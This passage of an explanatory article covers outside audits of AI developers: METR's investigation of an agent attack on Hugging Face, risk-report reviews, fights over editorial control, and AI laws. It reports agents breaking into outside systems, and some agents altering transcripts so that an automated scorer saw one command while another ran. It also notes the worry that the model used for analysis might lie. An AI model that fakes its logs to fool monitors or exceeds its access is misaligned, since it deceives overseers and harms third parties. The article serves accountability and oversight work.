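- They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and said was unavailable to its own researchers too.
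- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could describe the terms and state whether important information was missing.
- METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

METR said that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to METR's conclusions, except those the report noted. The report could quote only 30 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100.

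OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, found with a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR then picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It estimated that agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Sampling like this is a useful way to check whether an audited company has supplied everything. The check wasn't fully independent, because the messages also came from OpenAI, but METR saw no sign that the company had altered the transcripts.

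However, the agents had altered some of the transcripts. They believed that an automated scorer would read them, and some agents had developed a way to show one command in the transcript while running another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it could have missed subtler ones. Privacy auditors have to consider tampering with the evidence by the developer, but not by the model.

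The investigators also had to rely on a model they were investigating. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of that model. They noticed no deliberate lies in its work but weren't confident they would have caught any.

METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said this had influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. METR thinks a full investigation would also have to trace the behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the planned fixes address those causes. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

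### Outside reviews of risk reports

Reviewers of risk reports have had more time, but they mostly work from what the developer tells them. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although part of one could have been published with little downside. METR (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about the redactions in Anthropic's pilot report.

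The private answers changed some of METR's judgements. METR had first judged that Anthropic gave significantly inadequate information about whether training tasks rewarded power-seeking, but it downgraded this to a minor issue after seeing more. It also learned that Anthropic's automated scan of those tasks had failed on 4% of them, and that a published test of hidden sabotage had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. A review can therefore reveal facts that a reader of the developer's report would miss.

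It can't make a vague claim precise, though. METR complained that Anthropic never specified how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would be compatible with dangerous goals. METR also wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, because Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of employees.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint pilot assessment of the risks from their internal use of AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the assessment involved more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations. Such reviews remain optional. thezvi points out that the trust helping to oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but didn't.

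Even preparing for an outside investigation can reveal new incidents. While collecting material for METR in August, Anthropic found a batch of test runs that it had missed when its earlier review identified three hacking incidents. SecurityWeek reported that the batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system.

### Trade secrets and editorial control

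Developers have real reasons to limit auditors' access. Goyal and colleagues note that people have extracted training data, copied a model's abilities, inferred details of its design and found jailbreaks using only an API (the interface for sending a model queries). An auditor with access to weights or user data could do more damage, by accident or on purpose.

Companies also worry about embedded evaluation, in which staff from outside firms work on their premises. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies then sought significant control over publication because they feared that evaluators might reveal secrets or take them to competitors.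 The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company keeps a right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports but usually removes secret details. It added that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

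The same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. How a developer trained a model is commercially valuable, and it may also explain why the model misbehaves. In METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would let companies redact information to protect intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, but only for a limited time. It asks for evaluators to have the same access as a company's most trusted employees, with exceptions for customers' data. It also wants several evaluators at each company, none of them owned by an AI developer or paid according to their findings, and all protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unwelcome.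 One signatory is Florian Tramèr, whose team refuted the privacy claim for Backpropagation Clipping. His team didn't have to negotiate access for that audit because the developers had published their code.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require outside evaluation. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition may give companies another reason to use vague wording.

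The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the definition is narrow. It centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation and did not trigger the duty to report.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, including by documented adversarial testing. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act asks developers to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

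Members of the US Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill because it would create licensed organisations to verify developers' safety work, so that companies no longer assess their own. Goyal and colleagues argue that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. In their experiments, access to only a model's final answers was enough to measure a fairness gap, given enough queries, but useless for catching a developer who substituted answers.
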